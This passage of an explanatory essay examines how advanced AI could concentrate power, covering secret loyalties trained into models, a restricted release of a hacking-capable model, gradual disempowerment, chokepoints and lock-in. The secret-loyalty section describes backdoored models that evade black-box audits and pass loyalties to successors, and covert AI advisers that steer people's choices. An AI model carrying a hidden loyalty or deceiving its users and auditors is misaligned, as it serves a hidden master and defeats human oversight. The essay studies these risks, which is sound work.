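10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ (a million) and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10¹⁰ (ten billion).

The ten-thousandfold range reflects only uncertainty about the brain, and leaves out the possibility that AI will be more or less efficient than a brain. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, because recent progress in AI points to a lower figure for the brain and because AI researchers would probably soon find ways to make AI more efficient.

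An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. That makes the AI workforce equivalent to about 5 million people at the low end and 50 billion at the high end. The world has roughly 20 million full-time researchers and developers, so one company would have between a quarter and 2,500 times as much research labour as everyone else together. Even the low end would be a very large resource if it all went into one field, such as breaking into computer systems, but the rest of the world could hope to compete with it.

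The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person and never stopped could do about 300 working days of thinking in one day. Speed would help in a crisis, when the other side needs time to hold meetings. But running more copies and running them faster use the same chips, so a plotter could not have the largest workforce and the fastest one at once. Most of the chips would probably be serving customers. Someone who secretly diverted 1 per cent of them would have between 10,000 and 100 million copies.

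### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to work for a hidden master. This master, which *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the principal, may be a person, a company or a state. A narrow loyalty takes effect only in particular circumstances and leads to a limited set of actions. A system with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help the principal in everything it did and would use its own judgement about how.

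An AI system that was secretly loyal to a small group could work at full strength only for that group, which would give the group exclusive access to its full abilities even if millions of people used the system. It could also give the group's opponents bad advice, or let them believe it was less capable than it was. Rivals might install the system in their own offices without realising that it worked for someone else.

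The larger worry is that models could pass on a secret loyalty to their successors. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive whose AI research systems obey only him. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models help build later ones with the same loyalty, and the company eventually supplies them to ministries and armed forces. The executive would need to give the instruction only once. Human developers who still checked the work could interrupt the process, so the danger would grow as AI took over more of the research.

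Banerjee (2026) notes in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that later training could remove a model's secret loyalty, and that models sometimes learn something different from what their trainers intended. For example, a model meant to favour one dictator might come to favour dictators in general, which people would notice. Banerjee finds little evidence so far that these problems would stop a determined attacker.

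Researchers have trained simple secret loyalties into models to study them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open-weight models to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the relevant test conversations and almost never in others. Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models in several ways, without looking inside them. These attempts never succeeded when the questioner did not know who the politician was. When the questioner knew the name, even the best method worked only 17 per cent of the time. Checks of the training data were much better at finding the harmful examples.

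These models were far smaller than frontier models, and their loyalty was narrow. *AI Integrity* (2026) judges that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a hidden master across many situations, but that models may acquire them in the near future. It is unclear whether anyone could train a broad loyalty with today's methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for investigators to practise on. The models have hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that they do not admit to when asked directly.

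The nearest case in a widely used product may have been an accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, said it had not intended this and that the behaviour arose from the information the model had about its own origins. Users found it quickly because they could see the searches.

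Banerjee argues that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than AI that has gone wrong by accident. The list of likely principals is short, with perhaps 25 people of the highest priority, so investigators can test for loyalty to each. Someone also has to order the loyalty, and that order may leave a record. A plotter is also unlikely to corrupt every company's models in the same way, so models from different companies can check one another. This defence fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can judge its work, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

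Investigators also need a reason to look. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to find models that secretly favour a company or a foreign power, but not models that favour the executive itself. The American bodies best placed to examine frontier models are all part of the executive branch.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

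In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let them find and repair weaknesses in their own software. For a while, a private company decided who could use one of the most powerful hacking tools in existence, including for defence.

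Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. These abilities made the model dangerous in one field but fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

The restriction probably made a seizure of power less likely in the short term. Other developers were going to build similar models, and attackers would eventually get some of them. The restriction gave companies that ran important software time to repair it first. These companies also formed working relationships with Anthropic that could be useful in an emergency, when there would be no time to work out whom to trust.

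It also set a worrying precedent. Anthropic chose its partners by its own criteria, with no agreed public rules for who should qualify. An organisation left off the list had to wait, however important it was to its own country, and a government that needed the model to protect its networks depended on a foreign company's goodwill. A plotter could try to pressure or infiltrate any company in this position. Such restrictions also apply only to outsiders, so they don't stop the people who run the company from misusing the model.

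Exclusive access ended after two months, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months is short compared with the years most rulers have needed to secure their position, but it would be long enough to matter if AI progress were nine times as fast, since it would then bring a year and a half of ordinary progress.

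### Turning intelligence into power

80,000 Hours concedes that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of an institution. Whoever has the AI must use it to gain force, money or other people's consent, and each of these takes time and exposes them to resistance.

Force takes the longest to build from nothing. An AI workforce might design a new drone in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to get the materials, set up a factory and test the drone. Amdahl's law applies here too. If building and testing take up four years of a ten-year weapons programme, instant design still leaves a four-year programme. AI could shorten those four years by improving simulations and running many tests at once, and robots could do much of the labour if there were enough of them. Meanwhile, suppliers, neighbours and intelligence agencies would have a chance to notice the factory.

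Hacking is the most plausible shortcut because it requires no manufacturing, but hackers can take over only what computers already control. As long as armed forces consist mostly of people, a successful attack could disable radios, ground aircraft and cause chaos in the capital, but the soldiers would remain. Hacking would be much closer to decisive against an army of robots, because the attacker could turn the army's own weapons against the government. The danger from a lead in AI therefore depends partly on how far governments have automated their forces.

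Davidson and colleagues suggest that an AI workforce could earn trillions of dollars. But money comes mostly from selling things, and a company that sells its best AI to everyone no longer has exclusive use of it. It could instead sell an older model and keep the newest for itself, as companies already do for some months, or use its AI to make other products. Investors might also pay in advance for profits they expect later. All of these would work better for a company than for a secret group within it, which would have to explain where its money came from.

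Persuasion is the hardest to judge. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents advised people on decisions, with covert instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86 per cent of the time. This suggests that officials who rely on AI advisers could be easy to steer on matters where they have no firm view. Surrendering an elected government is a much bigger step, and Banerjee calls the idea of superhuman persuasion fairly speculative.

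Competition is another obstacle. An Anthropic pitch deck predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close competitors, so anyone planning a takeover with one company's models would have to expect opponents with models nearly as good. The prediction concerned later cycles and could still come true if one company automates its research well before the others. How quickly rivals catch up also depends on theft, copying and open-weight models.

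Finally, the view assumes that the people with access control the AI. Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies are handing research to systems whose goals they cannot verify, and that a misaligned system could pass its goals to its successors just as a loyal one could pass on its loyalty. A plotter who had removed every human colleague would have only other AI to check the AI's work. Such a person might take over a government on the advice of a system without realizing that it was pursuing goals of its own.

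## The view that control can pass without anyone seizing a chokepoint

Anyone who seizes an army or a payment network has to deal with people who might refuse to cooperate. Some researchers think ordinary people could lose that power to refuse without anyone seizing anything, because companies and governments could come to need less of their work and tax money, and so have less reason to listen to them. If they are right, defenders who guard only against a sudden seizure would miss this loss of power.

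### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also cannot run without people, which protects everyone even when nobody is trying to steer. A company has to pay its workers, who then spend their wages on things people want. A government that treats its population too badly runs short of taxes and loyal soldiers.

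AI could remove this dependence step by step. It becomes cheaper than people at one kind of work after another, and companies that insist on human decisions lose business to their rivals. Employers and students see this coming and spend less on training, so people become even less competitive. As wages shrink, people buy less, and producers turn to richer customers, increasingly other companies and AI systems. The government gets more of its revenue from AI profits and automates the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. The companies that gain most use their money to push for laws and attitudes that favour more automation.

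Control could pass this way without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities.

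Whether wages shrink depends mainly on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can measure how easily machines take the place of workers, just as it measures how easily one supplier can replace another. If machines become c times cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of capital income (such as profits and rents) to wages changes by the factor

c^(σ − 1).

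Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and the relative cost of machines halves, so that c is 2. If σ is 1, the wage share stays at 60 per cent. If σ is 2, capital income doubles relative to wages, from 40:60 to 80:60, and the wage share falls to 43 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the wage share rises to 68 per cent. The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that AI agents push σ above 1, because in some occupations they are near-perfect substitutes for workers.

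The argument also requires the remaining checks to fail. Voters could use the state to protect wages, for example, or consumers could refuse to buy from fully automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect such responses to be difficult because the same pressures would weaken every institution at once.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look more closely at what governments would gain from investing in people, and compare AI to oil. Many states that live off oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states, neglect schools and public services because they can pay their bills without taxing a productive population.

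The same thing could happen in an AI economy. If AI does most work more cheaply than people, income would move from workers to AI companies and to the owners of land, energy and compute. Governments would tax those companies instead of wages. Educating people and keeping them healthy would no longer bring in revenue, so governments competing with one another would cut that spending. People without wages could not pay for these services themselves, and they could not strike in protest.

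The record of oil states supports only part of this. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person per year between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each of them for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that Oman's ruler faced a serious threat of revolt and used welfare to buy support. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

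Norway escaped the resource curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with strong democracies did not. This suggests that AI wealth would do the most political damage where institutions are already weak. Pensioners are another reason to doubt that governments care only about revenue. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote.

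The curse would affect a rich democracy only if AI profits replaced wages as the main tax base and voters lost control over how the government spends the money. Changes in the tax base are easy to track. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

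### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative post from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how this could happen.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a head start never becomes more valuable. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year and one is a year ahead, it is always 3 per cent larger. Growth might work differently once AI and robots can do all human work. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise. In the simplest model the growth rate is proportional to output Y, so that

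dY/dt = kY², which gives Y = 1/(k(T − t)).

T is the date at which output would become infinite. Suppose two countries follow this curve, with the leader one year ahead. When the follower is n years from its own T, the leader is n − 1 years from its own, and the leader's economy is n/(n − 1) times as large as the follower's.

| Years until the follower's T | Leader's output divided by follower's | Leader's share of the two combined |
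|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10/9 = 1.1 | 53% |
| 2 | 2/1 = 2 | 67% |
| 1.1 | 1.1/0.1 = 11 | 92% |

The lead is one year in every row. It becomes decisive because a single year comes to contain so much growth.

No real economy can reach T. Robots need metals and electricity, and new supplies of both take years to arrive. When the leader levels off at some physical limit, the follower can reach the same level a year later. The leader would therefore have a short time to make its advantage permanent. Forethought suggests that it might do so by claiming the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

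Growth may never speed up this much. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, which would double output in under three years. World growth has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, treats Davidson's report as a useful thought experiment with limited methods. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

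Even if growth accelerated, trade would make it harder for one country to pull away. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together have more than half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

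Copying is a bigger obstacle. An American AI company would earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but the factories and robots would then be in Germany. To keep its lead, the American government would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable sales. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that copying would become much harder once AI had replaced the human staff, because nobody would be left to leak secrets or spy. That would help the leader protect its research, but rivals could still take apart any robot it sold them.

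Forethought thinks the most likely way to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips. That would use a chokepoint to slow everyone else down, so outgrowing is less of an alternative to the chokepoint view than it seems.

A single company would have a harder time. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would reach

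$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

The post estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would reach only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. The author later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company might first use AI to improve its AI. The government would still have strong reasons to step in long before a private company owned more industry than the rest of the country.

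### How elected leaders remove checks

In politics, a gradual loss of control could take the form of democratic backsliding, which leaders have already brought about without AI. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote. It wrote a new constitution, redrew the electoral districts, and forced out many senior judges by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with 45 per cent of the vote.

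In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004 and filled the new seats with supporters. After the opposition won the legislature in 2015, the court blocked most of what the new majority tried to do. The change was faster in El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional court on the first day of a new legislature in May 2021. Their replacements ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits.

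All three governments took control of the courts early. A constitutional court is close to a chokepoint because its few members make rulings that bind everyone else, and no other body can quickly replace it. A leader may have to win only one or two such fights to make the later steps legal, even though backsliding looks gradual from outside.

AI could make those later steps easier by helping a government draft complicated laws faster than opponents could read them and detect protests while they were still small. These effects are still mostly predictions. Orbán, Chávez and Bukele relied on ordinary legislative majorities and, at least at first, on real popularity. Poland's ruling party also took over the constitutional court and state television after 2015, but it lost power in the 2023 election, so voters can still remove a government that has captured only some of the checks on its power.

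### What the figures show so far

Early signs are easiest to look for in the United States, where labour's share of income has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8 per cent of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

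Most of the decline came before AI could have caused it. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960. GDN Online attributes the long fall to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. Prakken argues that the official figures are misleading because they count customs duties as part of output, even though neither workers nor owners receive that money. After removing such taxes, he found no decline from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 to early 2026.

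His data end in the first quarter of 2026. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the official index fell by nearly 2 per cent over the next two quarters. That could be an early effect of AI, but two quarters are too few to tell. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though it may already be replacing some younger ones, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

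Barr thinks much depends on whether AI companies keep competing. If they do, AI could become cheap and widely available, as the internet did. If a few companies win, their owners could take most of the gains. The market for AI models is still fairly competitive, while the market for AI chips is highly concentrated. Competition between AI companies would not necessarily protect workers, because the savings from automation could go to the owners of other businesses while wages fall as a share of income.

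Experts take the danger seriously, although it is less clear what they have in mind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They held three rounds in late 2025 and showed the specialists one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Those with relevant expertise put the chance that "power centralization" would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18 per cent on average, or 11 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. When all the specialists chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, 23.5 per cent included this one, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from random choices.

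These figures measure something broader than the probability of a takeover. The definition of power centralisation covered unequal distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Davidson's estimate for an AI-enabled coup is much lower, even though it covers 30 years instead of five. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

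### Whether people could change course

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument for gradual disempowerment includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing their jobs and influence can organise, and politicians can win votes by promising to help them. In an early sign of this, the American midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI, according to Reuters.

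Jedlička's objection suggests that a gradual loss of control is less likely, but it does not show that the public would win. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI exists, because people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, unrest over AI could give a leader an excuse to take emergency powers, turning a gradual loss of control into a sudden one.

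Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would solve the economic problem by making the political one worse. The government would depend less on taxes from workers, and people would rely on it for their income. Giving people shares in AI companies might be safer, since property is harder for a government to confiscate than a benefit is to cut. But owners would still need courts to protect their property, which is another reason to worry when a leader takes over the courts.

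Regulators could also require humans to make decisions in important jobs. A country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, so the rule would work best where several countries adopted it together or where relying on human judgement was only a small disadvantage.

All of these remedies take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress happening in a decade, and compares living through it to being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Labour's share of American income fell from 66 to 54 per cent over 65 years, which gave voters many chances to respond. At ten times the speed, the same fall would take six and a half years, with only one or two presidential elections in that time.

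## The view that leverage wears away, and the reply that AI could make rule permanent

Leverage gives the people subject to it a reason to escape. They look for new suppliers, copy the technology or join forces against whoever holds it. Whether a seizure of power lasts therefore depends partly on two lengths of time. Consolidation time is how long an actor needs to turn temporary leverage into control that no longer depends on it. Substitution time is how long the people under pressure need to find or build a replacement for what the chokepoint supplies. If substitution time is shorter, the actor loses the leverage before securing that control.

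Sceptics think the targets of this leverage usually escape it in time. Others reply that a ruler with advanced AI might have to prevent that only once, because AI could then keep the regime in place almost indefinitely.

### How using a chokepoint weakens it

Fishman writes that targets begin to adapt as soon as a sanction or export control takes effect, and that they get better with practice. One of Russia's most prestigious universities recently started a master's degree in sanctions evasion. Fishman advises against tightening restrictions gradually, since each small step gives the target time to prepare for the next. A usurper who first used a chokepoint to make modest demands would likewise give targets time to prepare for larger ones.

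Countries that are not yet targets adapt too. After the United States sanctioned Russia over Crimea in 2014, China concluded that it could be next. In 2015, China launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles payments in Chinese currency without Western intermediaries. European governments are now funding their own cloud services because four American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world market. Governments have also been building more economic weapons. Fishman reports in *The Age of Economic Warfare* that the number of trade restrictions enacted each year more than tripled between 2019 and 2024.

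Targets can escape most of the leverage by replacing only part of what they depend on. Clayton and colleagues calculate that an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market is enough. Fishman recommends that the United States diversify its rare-earth supply just enough to break China's monopoly. He thinks China is doing something similar in payments, with a parallel system that it could expand quickly in a crisis.

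Rivals can also work together to weaken a chokepoint. In February 2026, ministers from more than 50 countries met to discuss breaking China's hold on rare earths. The United States proposed a trade zone whose members would finance mines and refineries together, buy from one another, and set minimum prices to protect new refiners from being undercut by Chinese competitors. But countries may also try to protect themselves separately. Clayton and colleagues describe a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that leaves a shared market makes it less valuable to those that remain, giving them more reason to leave. For example, American rules that favour domestic products preceded similar European proposals.

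Farrell, Newman and Tan argue in *The Chokepoint Trap* (2026) that governments have fallen into a security dilemma, a term from the study of arms races. Each country's attempt to make itself safer frightens the others, who respond in kind until everyone is less safe. Governments count the chokepoints they hold and those others hold over them, but rarely consider what happens when many countries build up this power at once.

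ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, shows how the dilemma could escalate. If the United States forces it to stop selling its older machines to China, China may retaliate by withholding rare earths. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) also mentions a thought experiment by European researchers in which the Pentagon decides that losing control of ASML's machines would be as dangerous as the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington then demands a share in running the company, which would amount to nationalising a foreign firm.

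The security dilemma is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to rule the world through chokepoints, because each new chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build their own. It is less of an obstacle to a takeover within one country, because a government that prepares for economic war creates lists, licensing offices and emergency powers that a usurper would inherit.

Heavy use of a chokepoint does not always drive people away. In the three years after Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, the dollar gained share in international payments, mostly from the euro, the pound and the yen. Fishman argues that this happened because the governments behind all these currencies had joined in the freeze, so switching between them offered no protection. People leave a chokepoint when they have a safer alternative, and chokepoint holders who act together can delay their departure.

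The holder of a chokepoint may also limit its own use of it. David Kemp argues in C3 Solutions' *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat* that China built its minerals industry mainly for economic reasons. Restricting exports sacrifices the benefits the industry was meant to bring, which probably limits how far China will go. This restraint depends on a government that expects to stay in office and wants a healthy economy. A usurper who would go to prison if the attempt failed might accept much larger losses.

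### How long replacement has taken

The table compares four cases in which a country lost access to something important or began to fear that it would.

| Supply | Start of the disruption or search | State of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical masks | January 2020 | Plentiful in the United States by summer; N95 output quadrupled within a year |
| Refined rare earths | April 2025 | Supply still below normal in 2026; estimates of two to nine years for a replacement |
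| International payments | 2015 (launch of CIPS) | About 1,700 institutions after 11 years, against some 11,000 in SWIFT |
| Advanced chips | 2019 for the best lithography machines, 2022 for chips | China still has no extreme ultraviolet machines in late 2026 |

The differences come mostly from what a replacement requires. A mask factory needs simple machines and a few weeks of work. A refinery needs a lot of money, and its ore may have to come from a mine that hasn't been built. A payment system may fail to attract banks even if it works very well, because each bank wants to use the one that other banks use. CIPS reaches more than 120 countries, but Fishman thinks China wants it as insurance and isn't trying to replace the dollar system.

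Advanced chips require skills that take decades to build. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines make their light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with lasers 60,000 times a second. Farrell says China has trouble catching up with the United States on AI because it cannot buy these machines. The chokepoint still holds seven years after the Dutch government let the only export licence lapse. Chinese developers have partly worked around it with older machines, imported chips and better algorithms, so it may take much less time to find substitutes for what the machines provide than to build equivalent machines.

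Rare earths are the best test of whether a chokepoint wears away once its holder has used it openly. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) reports that China almost stopped exports in April 2025, then let most of them recover, but kept them well below normal levels through the first half of 2026. China also approved far fewer of the broad export licences than buyers had hoped after the truce. It still had its leverage about 17 months after the first controls, despite American, Japanese and European spending on new supplies.

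Teer adds that besides rare earths, China dominates many other industrial inputs, including batteries, some chemicals and gases, and older types of chip. When targets find a substitute for one input, the holder can restrict another. Targets then have to race to replace several inputs, since the holder may keep its leverage if even one chokepoint lasts.

A cutoff can also do so much harm so quickly that the target may give in long before a substitute is ready. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American components. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main business had stopped, and it survived only because Xi asked Trump to lift the ban.

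Hitler consolidated power in 18 months. He became chancellor in January 1933, had outlawed every other party by July, and in August 1934 took over the president's powers and received a personal oath from the army. Orbán remade Hungary's constitution and electoral rules within one four-year term, from 2010 to 2014. China's leverage from rare earths could last longer than a consolidation at Hitler's speed, and perhaps one at Orbán's, but its leverage from masks would have ended before either was half finished. But Hitler and Orbán consolidated power through parties, courts and police at home. Control over another country's magnet supply would not have given them any of these, and could have helped only by keeping foreign governments from interfering.

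### How long a lead in AI lasts

Replacements for AI models have come faster than replacements for minerals or chips. One measure of this is how the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, compare with the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers. A usurper who captured a leading AI company could stop its future releases but could not recall copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

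Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, close to the three months measured in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap is wider in some fields. In October 2026 the best open model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the cyber gap at four to seven months in August, down from six to ten months, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

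Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in capability, but its estimated lead was similar. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A competitor who stayed on the trend would have matched it in about seven months. Anthropic's exclusive control of models of that class ended after only two months, because it chose to release one.

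These gaps probably understate the leading companies' advantage. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. A four-month gap might then be seven or eight months. The measurements also start from models that companies have released, while their own staff may be using newer ones. And someone who downloads an equally good model but has a thousandth of the compute could run only about a thousandth as many copies.

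Open models have nevertheless become useful for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. If a usurper monopolised the best closed model, opponents would still have AI workers of their own, though these would be somewhat worse and probably fewer.

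Wide availability has drawbacks. AISI notes that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards, and that an open release creates a risk nobody can reverse. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The months of exclusive access that would help a usurper also give defenders time to repair software, so a policy that shortened them to prevent a monopoly would let ordinary attackers start earlier.

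### Whether faster AI helps the holder or the targets

Faster AI progress shortens a developer's lead if its rivals speed up too. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI then makes both improve ten times as fast. The rival now needs only 18 days to reach the leader's current level. The difference in ability is unchanged, but the leader has much less time to use it before the rival has the same ability. If the leading company or country keeps the methods to itself, so that only it speeds up, its lead grows instead.

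Other chokepoints involve a mixture of work that AI can speed up and work that it cannot. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction f of a job k times as fast, a job that used to take T years takes

T × (1 − f + f/k).

Take a usurper who would need four years to consolidate power and targets who could replace the chokepoint in two. Without AI, the targets win easily. Now let AI do some of the work ten times as fast for both sides, covering 80 per cent of consolidation but only 30 per cent of substitution:

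consolidation: 4 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 1.12 years

substitution: 2 × (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.46 years.

The usurper now wins by about four months. If AI could speed up only half of the work of consolidation, consolidation would still take 2.2 years and the targets would win. These numbers are invented, but they show that one side can gain much more from AI than the other even when both have equally good AI. A side gains less if its work depends more on construction, physical testing and people's willingness to change.

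Much of substitution is physical work, such as building refineries, while much of consolidation is paperwork, such as drafting decrees, reading intercepted messages and deciding which officials to dismiss. That difference favours an actor that controls minerals or chip factories. An actor that controls something made mostly of software, such as a payment platform or a model, would be in a weaker position because its targets could use AI to build a rival quickly, though they would still have to persuade people to switch.

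Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to doubt that consolidation would be so quick. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving rapidly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast it affects society. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that the use of AI in fields where mistakes are dangerous lags decades behind its invention. Armies and tax offices are such fields. If a usurper's AI systems took that long to come into use across government, almost any target would have time to find a substitute.

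Kapoor and colleagues also think AI is much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. A usurper's work is mostly open-ended. Nobody can check in advance whether a general will stay loyal or how a city will react to a curfew, and a failed experiment could bring down the regime. But these were early results, and AI has been improving quickly at long tasks. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

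Their argument applies less well to a dictator than to a hospital, because many of the delays they describe, such as trials, procurement procedures and professional standards, are rules that a ruler with enough authority can abolish. A government targeted by such leverage can also shorten delays in an emergency. Part of the nine years it takes to develop a rare-earth mine goes on permits and finance, which a frightened government can speed up. Neither side can order people to have experience with a new system or to trust it, so a ruler who gives automated units live ammunition before anyone knows how they behave risks his own life.

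Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they do not rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. They want more work on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. Resilience also helps in a race between consolidation and substitution, because a country with spare suppliers and independent courts can hold out longer while it builds a replacement.

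### The argument that AI could make rule permanent

The sceptics question whether a usurper could keep power for the first few years. Other researchers have asked what would happen if one did. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century. In 2021 he wrote that one of the weakest points in his case was lock-in, the idea that AI might produce societies that remain stable for billions of years. He admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it.

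In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to build one.

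Their argument begins with preserving the ruler's goals. Written instructions do this poorly, because successors have to guess what the writer would have wanted in unforeseen situations. An AI system could instead spend years learning the ruler's views on a huge range of cases. Whenever a hard question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy, describe the situation and ask for a decision. It could keep identical copies in many places, so that no single fire or earthquake would destroy them all.

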